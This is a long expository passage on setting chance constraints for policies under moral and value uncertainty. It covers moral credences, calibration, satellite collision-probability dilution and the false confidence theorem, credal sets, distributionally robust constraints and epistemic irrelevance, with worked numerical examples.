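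For example, suppose ten reward models score an answer, and eight give it 10 points while two give it 0. The mean is 8. The cautious score is 7.0 for β = 10 and 1.6 for β = 1. The formula for normal distributions gives −0.9 for β = 1, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, because these scores are far from normally distributed.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a score by Bayesian reasoning, without an adversary. It is the same formula with both minus signs removed, and for β = 1 it gives the answer 9.8 points, well above the mean. A planner's caution therefore has to come from the adversary, a chance constraint or some other attitude to risk, because a posterior alone doesn't produce it.

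The derivation of the exponential bound applied Markov's inequality to the same average that the cautious score uses, E[exp(−r/β)], with θ in place of 1/β. The same step shows that if a policy's cautious score is at least 200 + β log(1/ε), the credence that it scores below 200 is at most ε, with or without independence. For 100 independent one-point weights and β = 3.3, the cautious score is at most about 15.2 points below the nominal total, and β log(1/0.01) is another 15.2. Together they make up the earlier reserve of 30.3.

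All these calculations depend on the posterior. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance is useful only if it reflects how uncertain the reward is. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, even before allowing for mistakes the models share. The human comparisons at least provide data to update on, but an official who wants a posterior over correct values needs to decide what would count as evidence about them.

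### Moral bets that never settle

Nobody can observe how much weight the orchid truly deserves, so a bet that it deserves more than the government gives it could never be settled, unlike a bet on a factory's machine hours, which is settled at the end of the day. If the reason to be coherent is that incoherent people lose money, that reason doesn't seem to apply to the bet about the orchid.

Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, considers the objection that bets on moral claims can't be settled, and replies that many bets on ordinary facts can't be settled either. Nobody could collect on a bet about how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died out, yet people can have credences about it. To the answer that such a bet could at least be settled in principle, Vallinder responds that we can imagine betting on a moral claim just before God announces whether it is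 true. We can even just imagine someone who believes this will happen.

A second objection starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that basic moral truths hold necessarily. If utilitarianism, for instance, is necessarily true, anyone who bets against it is bound to lose, so the betting argument would seem to require everyone to be certain of it. Vallinder adopts an answer from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, who counts a loss as certain only if the bets would lose however one interpreted their non-logical words. A bet against utilitarianism doesn't lose under every interpretation, but the official's bets in the two-weight example do, because the loss of 15 cents depends only on how "and" and "not" work.

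Money causes another problem because its value may depend on which moral view is correct. Vallinder borrows a solution from David Christensen, who asks us to imagine an agent that cares only about money and values each dollar equally. If this agent's credences justify a set of bets that is logically certain to lose, the credences are defective, and they would be defective in anyone else. Vallinder admits that the argument is weaker for people who think it irrational to bet against one's moral convictions.

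Another argument doesn't use bets and starts from the idea that credences should be close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls this approach accuracy-first epistemology. Suppose the official has a credence of 0.6 that the orchid's weight is too low and 0.6 that it isn't. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0. The official's inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever claim is true. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5 it would be 0.50 in both cases, so the official could become more accurate without learning anything about orchids. Vallinder cites a general result that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, credences can be improved in this way exactly when they break the rules of probability. Vallinder sees no reason why accuracy should work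 differently for moral claims.

Savage's approach transfers less well. Vallinder argues that theorems of this kind, when applied to moral uncertainty, assume that one can always compare how much is at stake under different moral theories. It is doubtful that a utilitarian's points and a rights theorist's points measure the same thing. The government's requirement of 200 points already depends on such comparisons, because it applies the same threshold to every admissible value function. An official who rejects these comparisons would have trouble saying what counts as a violation, let alone assigning it a credence.

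### Confidence and good reasons

If any coherent credences are allowed, an official can make the probability of violation as small as they like by being very confident. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, agrees that frequencies don't suit basic moral claims, which are timeless, and that people clearly do have intermediate degrees of confidence in such claims. But he thinks confidence alone is not enough, since it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi for terrible acts because he was very confident in the moral view behind them. The relevant factor seems to be how well grounded the confidence is.

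Sepielli prefers what some philosophers call epistemic probabilities. Someone who says there is probably life on other planets expresses a credence, but they are talking about planets, not their own mind, so others can reply that the statement is mistaken. Similarly, someone who thinks the arguments support 20% can challenge an official who announces a 1% probability of violation.

Moral arguments can apparently raise or lower such a probability without settling the matter. Sepielli gives the example of pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One possible reason to think this wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push, but not certain, since there may be other reasons not to.

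Explaining where the numbers come from is harder. Given all the facts, every truth has a probability of 1. For a coin toss, we get 1/2 by leaving out facts about the future and about the coin's exact motion. Sepielli notes that this has no obvious equivalent for basic moral claims, which don't lie in the future and aren't too small to see. If people can know all of them by reflection alone, it is unclear which to treat as evidence and which as uncertain. Sepielli suggests that some moral knowledge may be harder to acquire than the rest, but doesn't develop the idea. This problem is worse for the official's 1% than for most moral probabilities, because the 1% depends on credences about the extremes of 100 weights and about how the weights are related. Vallinder thinks imprecise credences may be a better model of moral belief, and a credal set could represent them.

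### Credences without moral facts

So far, the official's credences have been about which value function is correct. According to expressivism, moral statements don't describe facts. Someone who calls a policy wrong expresses an attitude similar to a desire, such as disapproval. If so, it is less clear what it means to have a credence of 0.8 that the policy is wrong.

Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* sets out two difficulties. The first comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, who pointed out that moral judgments vary in two ways. A person can be more or less certain that eating meat is wrong, and can also think it slightly or very wrong. A single attitude like disapproval varies only in strength, so it can't represent both. A chance constraint on values needs both, because the orchid's weight represents its importance, while the official's credence about that weight represents how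 certain the official is.

*Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012) argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can meet this challenge. As Beddor describes the solution, a moral judgment has two parts, an attitude such as blame and a further attitude towards blaming. Someone who strongly approves of mildly blaming meat-eaters is nearly certain that eating meat is slightly wrong, while someone who half-heartedly approves of severely blaming them thinks it may be very wrong. Beddor develops a version in which the second part is the degree to which a person plans to adopt the first.

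The second difficulty matters more for the budget. Beddor observes that credences are supposed to obey the rules of probability, and that it is doubtful whether degrees of desire or disapproval have to. For example, it is unclear why someone's approval of blaming people for an act and their approval of not blaming them should add up to 1. Unless such rules apply, the official's attitudes towards 100 separate weights need not imply any particular attitude towards their total. Julia Staffel divides the problem in the same way, according to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. In a 2019 paper, Staffel argues that expressivists must find an attitude that comes in degrees and also defend rational constraints on those degrees. The betting and accuracy arguments in their usual form don't provide this defence, since they refer to whether claims are true.

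MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), that people are in fact uncertain about fundamental moral questions, and that any theory of moral judgment should explain this. If expressivists can't, that may be a reason to doubt expressivism rather than moral credences. This seems a fair defence of the existence of moral uncertainty, but it is less convincing as a defence of the budget, which requires the uncertainty to obey precise rules.

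Even philosophers who accept moral credences may reject some of those rules. The University of Maryland's *Fabrizio in Analysis on credences* (2025) summarizes an argument by Fabrizio Cariani that rationality doesn't require credences in normative claims to behave fully like credences in factual ones, because normative claims are sensitive to information. For example, what a doctor ought to prescribe can depend on what the doctor knows. The argument may apply less to the weights, because the importance of quiet streets doesn't seem to change when the government learns more about traffic.

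### Values with no exact answer

The problem is different for the city council that values a kilometre of river at between 3 and 8 healthy years, because if its preferences are incomplete, it has no exact rate within that range. An official might say that they are 23% confident that the rate is below 4.17, the point at which the river project fails the council's requirement. But the claim that the rate is below 4.17 is then neither true nor false, so even complete information could not settle a bet on it, and no credence in it could be more accurate than another.

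The official could instead form a credence about a related fact, such as which rate the council would choose if it had to pick one next year. A claim about that rate will be true or false, and a bet on it could be settled. But a chance constraint based on this credence would protect the project against the council's choice next year, which may be no better than a refusal to choose.

The official may also be unsure whether there is an exact rate. Suppose their credence that there is one is 60%, and if there is, they consider every rate from 3 to 8 equally likely. Their credence that there is an exact rate and the project fails under it is then 0.6 × 23%, or about 14%. If there is no exact rate, which they give the remaining 40%, the project fails under some admissible value functions and passes under others. If the council counts that as a violation, the total credence in a violation is 54%.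 Otherwise, it stays at 14%. The official can't choose between these figures by refining their credences about the rate, because the figures differ only in what the council means by a violation.

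## Does a small degree of belief in violation mean that violations are rare?

When an official gives a policy a 1% chance of failing, many people take this as a prediction that about one in a hundred such policies will fail. Whether they are right depends on the official's calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time, and similarly for every other probability.

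Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one.

### Why coherent people expect to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that people whose credences obey the rules of probability must expect to be well calibrated. The theorem concerns a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A critic picks days on which to test the forecasts, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew at the time, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%". The forecaster must then be certain that, if the critic picks infinitely many days,

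(share of the chosen days with rain) − (average forecast for those days) → 0.

This is because the forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, whatever happened before. Otherwise they would have made a different forecast. The exponential bound held under some kinds of dependence for the same reason.

The certainty in this theorem is the forecaster's own, so it is not evidence that the forecaster is calibrated. In a comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days. Oakes (1985) showed that, for any forecasting method, there is a possible sequence of outcomes for which the forecasts are not calibrated. For example, it could rain on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

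Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose 80% of past temperatures were higher than the forecaster's medians, the values they thought each temperature was equally likely to fall above or below. A coherent forecaster must remain certain that the share will approach 50% in the long run, however strong the evidence against this. Dawid thought a sensible person would revise their forecasting method, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane was less worried, because coherence only requires consistency and no finite run of forecasts can contradict a claim about the infinite future.

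The theorem doesn't cover the official's credences about correct values, because the official never learns the outcomes. Without that feedback, a coherent person can even be certain of being miscalibrated. For example, if an official gives each of 1,000 policies a 1% chance of failing, and they all fail under the same value functions, then either all of them fail or none do, so the official knows that the share of failures won't be 1%.

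### Checking forecasts against answers

To check someone's calibration, we need many forecasts and a way to find out what happened in each case. Small probabilities require especially many forecasts. A person whose "1%" events occur 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases. We need about 300 such cases with no events to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

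Weather forecasters have this kind of record, and Dawid cites evidence that experienced ones are well calibrated on the whole. Other experts do much worse. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used ten years of surveys in which financial executives predicted the US stock market's return over the following year. Each executive gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If the executives had been well calibrated, the return would have fallen between the two figures about 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts it did so only 36% of the time. These forecasts amount to far fewer than 13,300 independent tests, though, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return.

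If the official is as overconfident as the executives, and the official's errors are normally distributed around their best estimates, then those errors are about 2.7 times as large as the official thinks. Policies that the official gives a 1% chance of falling short would then fall short about 20% of the time.

But we can't check whether this describes the official, because nobody can look up how much the orchid truly matters. We could test the official on questions with known answers, such as population sizes or past prices, and correct their credences about values accordingly. This would help only if people are about as overconfident about values as about facts, which we also can't check.

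### When worse data make a collision look less likely

Satellite operators often have to act on small credences. They use tracking data to estimate how close two objects will pass, and calculate a probability of collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) showed in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that this probability can be low simply because the data are poor.

The two objects are either on a collision course or not, and the randomness is in the measurement errors. But the standard calculation treats the true position of one object relative to the other as random, normally distributed around the estimate. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming that all relative positions were equally likely before the measurements.

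Let R be the combined radius of the objects, D the estimated distance between them at their closest approach, and S the standard deviation of the estimate in each direction. The objects collide if the point lies within a circle of radius R. When S is much larger than R, the probability of this is roughly the area of the circle times the probability density there:

πR² × exp(−D²/2S²) / (2πS²) = (R²/2S²) exp(−D²/2S²).

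Suppose the estimated distance is five times the combined radius R. The probability of collision rises from about 0.2% when S is 1.6R to about 1.5% when S is 3.5R, because a less certain estimate makes a collision more plausible. The probability then falls to 0.12% at 20R and 0.002% at 160R, because the distribution is so spread out that little of it lies within the circle. This decline is called probability dilution. Taken at face value, it would mean that operators could make satellites safer by tracking them less accurately.

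The formula also caps the probability at about R²/2S², even if the estimate points to a direct hit. When S is 10R, the cap is 0.5%, so the operator is always at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe. Balch and colleagues note that uncertainties this large are normal, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

Operators know that these probabilities tend to be small, so they use low thresholds. A NASA team treated anything above 0.044% as high risk. To see how well a threshold T works, suppose the objects are heading for a direct hit. Because of measurement error, the estimated distance D varies, and exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The calculated probability therefore exceeds T with a probability of about

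1 − 2TS²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give a more general version of this formula. For NASA's threshold it reproduces the results that Balch and colleagues found by simulation:

| Uncertainty S | Highest possible collision probability | Chance of flagging a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.5% | 91.2% |
| 20R | 0.125% | 64.8% |
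| 40R | 0.03% | 0% |

The chance of detecting a collision falls to zero when the uncertainty reaches about 34R, or 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of five metres. Using records from three NASA missions and a threshold of 0.01%, Morris and colleagues estimated that operators would detect 71%, 39% and 70% of direct hits one day ahead.

### Calibrated forecasts that miss every collision

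Diluted probabilities can still be well calibrated. Suppose the data on a million encounters are so poor that each gets a collision probability of 0.01%, and 100 of them end in a collision. The probabilities match the frequency exactly, but an operator who acts only when the probability exceeds 0.044% would not act on any of the 100 collisions. Calibration depends on how often events with a given forecast probability occur, but the operator also needs to know what share of collisions the forecasts warn of.

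Some practitioners therefore see nothing wrong with diluted probabilities. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, concluded that operators deciding whether to act should treat these probabilities like any others. This is reasonable if most objects with poorly known paths miss. But Morris and colleagues doubt that the calculated probabilities match long-run frequencies, because the calculation assumes that all relative positions are equally likely beforehand, and nobody has shown that they occur equally often.

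### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that a similar problem can arise whenever someone uses data to form a probability distribution over a fixed unknown quantity. Let θ be that quantity, consisting of one or more real numbers, and let x be the data. The method must produce a distribution with a probability density over the possible values of θ, and for almost all data this density must have a finite maximum. Let Belₓ(A) be the probability that the method gives to a set A after seeing x. Then for any true value θ and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

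P(Belₓ(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

Here P is the frequency over repeated draws of the data, with θ fixed. In other words, whatever levels of credence and frequency we choose, there is a false claim to which the method assigns at least that much credence at least that often.

The proof takes a region around the true value that is small enough to almost always receive a probability of at most α. The false claim that θ lies outside this region then receives a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, if the distribution for a single number is always normal with a standard deviation of 1, its density never exceeds 0.4. An interval of width 0.025 around the true value therefore gets a probability of at most 1%, and the method assigns a probability of at least 99% to the false claim that the number lies outside that interval, whatever the data.

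Few people would care about that claim, and we could only construct it because we knew the true value. Carmichael and Williams (2018) point out in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* that such sets are not a concern in themselves, although some may matter in practice. One matters for the satellites, because the claim that they will miss is the claim that a point lies outside a small circle. Balch and colleagues also recommend checking in each application whether the affected claims matter in practice, but they conclude more broadly that frequentists are right to reject probabilities for non-random events. The theorem alone doesn't seem to establish this, since it allows for probabilities that work well for every claim a particular user cares about.

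### Acting when uncertainty regions overlap

Balch and colleagues propose a rule that does limit the risk. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and moves the satellite if the ellipsoids overlap or come within the objects' combined radius of each other. If the errors are normal and unbiased, each ellipsoid misses the object's true position about 0.113% of the time. When a collision is coming and both ellipsoids contain the true positions, the ellipsoids must be close enough to trigger the rule. The operator can therefore overlook a collision only if at least one ellipsoid misses, which happens at most 0.227% of the time. This limit holds even if the errors for the two objects are dependent, because the probability that at least one ellipsoid misses is never more than the sum of the two individual probabilities.

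Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, so the operator acts more often and false alarms increase, while the cap on missed collisions stays the same. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, accept the criticism of collision probabilities but think that rules based on such regions would cause unacceptably many false alarms. They favour a significance test in which the operator assumes a collision is coming and dismisses the danger only if the estimate would then be very surprising.

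Tests of this kind can also lead to many more warnings and manoeuvres. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, applied one to about 75,000 encounters recorded by NASA. With a threshold of 0.01%, the test flagged 11,576 of them, while 315 had a collision probability above the same threshold. The records contain no collisions, so we can't tell from them how many of the extra warnings were worthwhile. Morris and colleagues report a preliminary estimate that operators would need about eight times as many manoeuvres. They also note that a threshold of 10% or more would still detect at least as many collisions as current practice, so much of the increase comes from demanding a much lower rate of missed collisions.

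### Do confidence distributions avoid the problem?

The satellite paper appeared in a journal in 2019. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) replied in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the Bayesian calculation was at fault. They recommended a confidence distribution, which looks like a Bayesian posterior but is constructed to have correct coverage. This means that if we draw the data repeatedly, intervals from zero to the distribution's 90% point contain the true distance 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

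They simulated two satellites at a true distance of 1.99, where any distance below 2 meant a collision. As the measurement error grew, the Bayesian method became more and more confident that the satellites would miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of the simulated cases. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the confidence in a collision was 22%, while the Bayesian probability was just under 5%. They concluded that confidence distributions are free of false confidence.

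In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) answered that this holds only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is at most 2". They simulated satellites whose true distance was 2 and considered the false claim that it was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. The confidence distribution tended to give this claim high confidence. They propose giving up additivity, the rule that the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. With poor data, an analyst could then have little confidence in either a collision or a miss.

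They also acknowledged that a satellite navigator only cares about one-sided claims about the distance, so the method Cunen and colleagues proposed works for the original problem. The disagreement is about whether a confidence distribution can answer other questions. According to *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023), the theorem doesn't apply to the satellites' confidence distribution, because that distribution puts a positive probability on a distance of exactly zero and so has no ordinary density there. This objection to the theorem is fair, but the simulated counterexample doesn't depend on the theorem.

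### Ignorance about values can pass a 1% test

A belief about values can be diluted in the same way. Suppose a city wants to buy a piece of land, and let v be the amount by which nature matters more than the city's best estimate, in some suitable unit. If v is below 2, the purchase is worthwhile because the city can build housing on the land. If v is above 3, it is worthwhile because the city can turn the land into a nature reserve. Between 2 and 3, neither use is valuable enough, so the purchase fails. (We assume that the city will choose the better use.)

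An official's belief about v is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s. The table gives their credence that the purchase fails. For comparison, it also gives their credence that v is above 2, which would be their credence in failure if the city could only build housing.

| Standard deviation s | Fails if v is between 2 and 3 | Fails if v is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
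| 2 | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 42.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 49.2% |

With a 1% limit on the credence in failure, the purchase passes if s is below about 0.86 or above about 40. An official with s = 2 would have to reject it, while one who had almost no idea how much nature matters could approve it. An official could therefore get the purchase approved by claiming to be more ignorant.

The calculation is correct. If the official has good reason to think that v could easily be 150 or −80, it is unlikely to fall between 2 and 3. But people may also choose s = 100 to express that they know nothing, and the same calculation then makes them 99.6% confident that the purchase is acceptable. A satellite operator could defend a similar figure by showing that most poorly tracked objects miss, but the city has no record of how often v falls between 2 and 3.

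The right-hand column has no dilution, because the values that cause failure have no upper limit. As s grows, the credence in failure approaches 50%, so an ignorant official rejects the purchase. The same is true of the policy with 100 weights, which fails whenever the total loss exceeds the reserve. If the loss is normally distributed around zero, the credence that it exceeds 24.3 points rises from 0.8% to 40% when the standard deviation increases from 10 to 100 points.

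This fits a result in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024). For normally distributed data and a flat prior, claims that put a one-sided limit on a weighted sum are safe from false confidence. The affected claims include those that place the unknown outside a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The claim that the land purchase is acceptable has this form, because it places v outside the interval from 2 to 3. If a policy must instead satisfy several linear constraints at once, the value functions under which it passes form a convex set. The claim that the policy fails is then the vulnerable one, so false confidence would tend to make the government too cautious.

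The false confidence theorem concerns how often a method would mislead us if we drew the data again, so it does not apply directly to an official who formed a belief about v without any data. It could apply if the belief came from answers to a questionnaire, since those answers might have been different. The figures in the table follow from spreading a fixed amount of credence over a wider range, so they require neither data nor the theorem.

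Elkantassi and colleagues mention that some satellite teams guard against dilution by calculating the highest collision probability that any level of uncertainty would produce. For the land purchase, the equivalent maximum is about 9.7%, which occurs when s is about 2.5. If an official used that figure whenever s was larger, claiming more ignorance would no longer help the purchase pass. Balch and colleagues doubted that such a correction would make collision probabilities reliable, but did not rule it out.

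## Can a set of probability distributions replace a single one?

In the land example, if the city went by the highest probability of failure that any standard deviation would give, about 9.7%, an official could no longer get the purchase approved by claiming ignorance. A credal set extends this idea to other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the official is also unsure of the centre, and keeps every normal distribution with a centre from −3 to 3 and a standard deviation from 1 to 100. The maximum then rises to about 38%. Greater ignorance adds distributions to the set, which can never lower the maximum.

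### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, just as the upper probability is the highest. Each determines the other:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A.

Lower probabilities don't have to be additive, so a person can have little confidence both that a policy will fail and that it will pass. Chau, Caprio and Muandet consider this reasonable for someone with limited information (*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, 2025).

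The philosopher Isaac Levi represented beliefs by sets of distributions, while the statistician Peter Walley started from bets. *Imprecise Probability Trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) summarizes Walley's approach. De Finetti had assumed that a person has one fair price for each ticket, at which they would either buy or sell it. Walley allows a gap between the person's highest buying price and lowest selling price, and at prices in between they can decline to trade.

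In an example from De Cooman and Hermans, an urn holds red, green and blue balls. A person will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next ball is green, and the same for red and for blue, so the lower probability of each colour is 25%. Buying the red and blue tickets for 50 cents together has the same result as selling a green ticket for 50 cents. Either way, the person loses 50 cents if the ball is green and gains 50 cents if it isn't. The upper probability of green is therefore 50%. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives each colour at least 25%.

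### A chance constraint for every distribution

A government with a credal set can require that

upper probability of violation ≤ ε.

A policy meets this constraint only if its probability of violation is at most ε under every distribution in the set. Optimization researchers call this formula a distributionally robust chance constraint and the set an ambiguity set. *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (Zhang, Jiang and Shen, 2016) gives the example of a hospital that assigns surgeries to operating rooms and wants each room to finish on time with high probability. Planners often have only past cases, and a schedule based on one estimated distribution may do badly on new patients. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the schedule to work for every distribution that fits the estimated means and variances.

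The hospital and the government can use the same mathematics, but their sets of distributions mean different things. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023) describes the goal as a set that contains the true distribution with high probability. Surgery times plausibly have a true distribution, but a fixed, unknown weight doesn't have one in that sense, so the government's set can only represent the opinions that its evidence doesn't rule out.

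To see what such a constraint costs, suppose the official knows the mean and standard deviation of a policy's total loss but not the shape of its distribution. Let X be the loss measured in standard deviations above its mean, so that X has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive k and u, Markov's inequality applied to (X + u)² gives

P(X ≥ k) ≤ E[(X + u)²] / (k + u)² = (1 + u²) / (k + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This bound is Cantelli's inequality. No better bound is possible, because a loss of k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and a gain of 1/k otherwise has the required mean and variance. To keep the probability at or below ε, the official needs a reserve of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations above the mean loss.

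| Allowed probability ε | Multiplier for a normal distribution | Multiplier if only the mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces this formula to work by Lanckriet and colleagues and El Ghaoui and colleagues between 2001 and 2003. Bertsimas and colleagues give the same guarantee for an ellipsoid, whose radius replaces k.

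At 1%, the reserve is more than four times as large as for a normal distribution. In the earlier example, where the error in each of 100 weights has a standard deviation of half a point, the reserve rises from 11.6 to 49.7 points if the errors are uncorrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 164 points. The policy can't lose more than 100 points, so in that case the formula doesn't reduce the reserve below the maximum loss.

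Under the worst distribution for the uncorrelated errors, the policy has a 99% chance of doing half a point better than its nominal total and a 1% chance of doing 49.7 points worse. This is a fairly natural belief to have about values, though it would be a strange one about surgery times. Someone might think the government's weights are about right and still give 1% credence to a rival moral view under which many of them are badly wrong together.

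Zhang and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimated mean and variance. If the mean could be off by half a standard deviation and the average squared error could be 25% larger than estimated, the multiplier at 1% rises from 9.95 to 11.2. The increase is small because the original set already contained very unfavourable distributions.

Other summaries of the spread can be even less helpful. Suppose the official knows that the total loss has mean zero and that its average absolute value is a share d of its maximum. Gains and losses balance, so losses contribute half of that average. Markov's inequality then gives a reserve of d/(2ε) times full protection, capped at full protection. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) derives this multiplier. At ε = 1%, an average absolute value of only 2% of the maximum requires full protection.

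### Irrelevance instead of independence

None of these sets uses the assumption that made the original budget so small, which is that errors in different weights are independent. Cozman (2009) proved in *Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance* that a weaker judgment can replace that assumption.

The upper expectation of a quantity is its highest expected value under any distribution in the set. Earlier quantities are epistemically irrelevant to the next one if learning about them wouldn't change the upper expectation of any function of that next quantity. In other words, the bounds on the official's beliefs about the next weight would stay the same.

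Errors may still depend on one another under the individual distributions in the set. Suppose the official thinks the chance that a weight is at its harmful end lies between 45% and 55%. Under one distribution, this chance might be 55% after a harmful error and 45% after a helpful one, so that errors tend to repeat. Irrelevance allows this, as long as the official's bounds remain 45% and 55% whatever the earlier errors were. Cozman suggests that disagreement among several decision-makers could be one reason for using this weaker condition.

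For the budget, it is enough that the bounds on each deviation's expected value stay the same, a condition that Cozman calls weak irrelevance. Suppose the upper expectation of every deviation is at most zero, so that the weights don't lean in the harmful direction under any distribution in the set. Take any one of these distributions. Given the earlier deviations, the expected value of ηₙ is still at most zero. By the straight-line argument behind Hoeffding's inequality, the expected value of exp(θηₙ) is then at most exp(θ²/2), whatever the earlier deviations were. We can therefore remove the last deviation from the sum:

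E[exp(θ(η₁ + … + ηₙ))] ≤ exp(θ²/2) × E[exp(θ(η₁ + … + ηₙ₋₁))].

Doing this for all n deviations leaves exp(nθ²/2), and Markov's inequality with θ = Γ/n gives exp(−Γ²/2n). Because the argument works for every distribution in the set,

upper probability that η₁ + … + ηₙ ≥ Γ is at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

(The proof calculates an expectation in two stages. This is always legitimate if each deviation can take only finitely many values.)

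So the exponential bound is unchanged, and 100 weights again need a budget of 30.3 for a 1% limit. The official doesn't have to choose one distribution or believe that the errors are symmetric. The condition also has to hold in only one order, with earlier weights irrelevant to later ones.

### Uncertain means

An official who isn't sure that the errors balance out could say only that the mean of each deviation lies between −δ and δ. The upper expectation of each deviation is then δ. Cozman's theorem in its general form limits how far the total can exceed the sum of the upper expectations, which is nδ. The budget becomes

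Γ = nδ + √(2n ln(1/ε)),

capped at n, where it reaches full protection. This is the same budget as for a known bias of δ in the harmful direction, but the official can't remove an unknown bias by adjusting the nominal values.

| Number of weights | 1% budget with δ = 0 | Share of n | 1% budget with δ = 0.1 | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 30% | 40.3 | 40% |
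| 2,000 | 135.7 | 7% | 335.7 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 429 | 2% | 2,429 | 12% |

As a share of n, the number of weights, the budget is δ + 3.03/√n. With δ = 0, this share approaches zero as n grows, so the saving compared with full protection approaches 100%. With δ = 0.1, the share stays above 10%, and beyond about 920 weights most of the budget protects against the uncertain means.

A better bound wouldn't remove this floor. The official's set may include a distribution in which 2,000 independent errors are each harmful with probability 55%. The total is then usually about 200, and a policy with the old budget of 135.7 fails about 93% of the time.

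The official also needs a larger budget if they don't say which means are more likely. In the earlier example, an official who was 95% sure that the chance of a harmful error lay between 40% and 60% needed a budget of about 32. If they treat 40% and 60% as fixed limits and have no opinion about the values in between, δ is 0.2 and the formula gives 50.3. Part of the increase comes from the bound, since 42 would be enough if the errors were independent coin tosses with the same unknown bias.

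### An irrelevance condition that is too weak

Irrelevance concerns what the official would believe after learning about some of the errors. This is awkward to define for evidence the official considers impossible. Cozman gives an example to show that applying the condition only to evidence with positive probability under every distribution in the set doesn't solve the problem.

For the 100 weights, the example credal set consists of three distributions and their mixtures. Under the first, every weight is certain to be at its helpful end. Under the second, there is a 2% chance that all the weights are at their harmful ends and a 98% chance that all are at their helpful ends. Under the third, each weight independently has a 2% chance of being at its harmful end.

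The upper probability that each weight is at its harmful end is 2%, so the upper expectation of its deviation is −0.96. If Cozman's theorem applied, the upper probability that the total exceeds about −66 would be at most 1%. But under the all-or-nothing distribution the total equals 100 with probability 2%, so the policy breaks the 1% limit for every budget below 100.

Under that distribution, a single harmful error would imply that all the other errors are harmful too. The weak condition doesn't account for this because the credal set also includes a distribution that makes every weight helpful, under which harmful errors are impossible. Including that one distribution prevents the condition from taking into account what the others imply given a harmful error.

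Adding more weights doesn't help. In an endless sequence of such weights, the law of large numbers would make the average deviation settle within the range of its expected values, but here there is always a 2% chance that it ends up at the opposite extreme. Cozman shows that the theorem holds again if the condition covers any evidence with a positive probability under at least one distribution.

### Ignorance and full protection

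An official could include every distribution over the intervals in the set. De Cooman and Hermans call this the vacuous model and say it represents complete ignorance. If the policy fails under at least one value function in the intervals, the set contains a distribution that gives that value function a probability of 1, so the upper probability of violation is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The chance constraint therefore requires full protection for every ε below 1.

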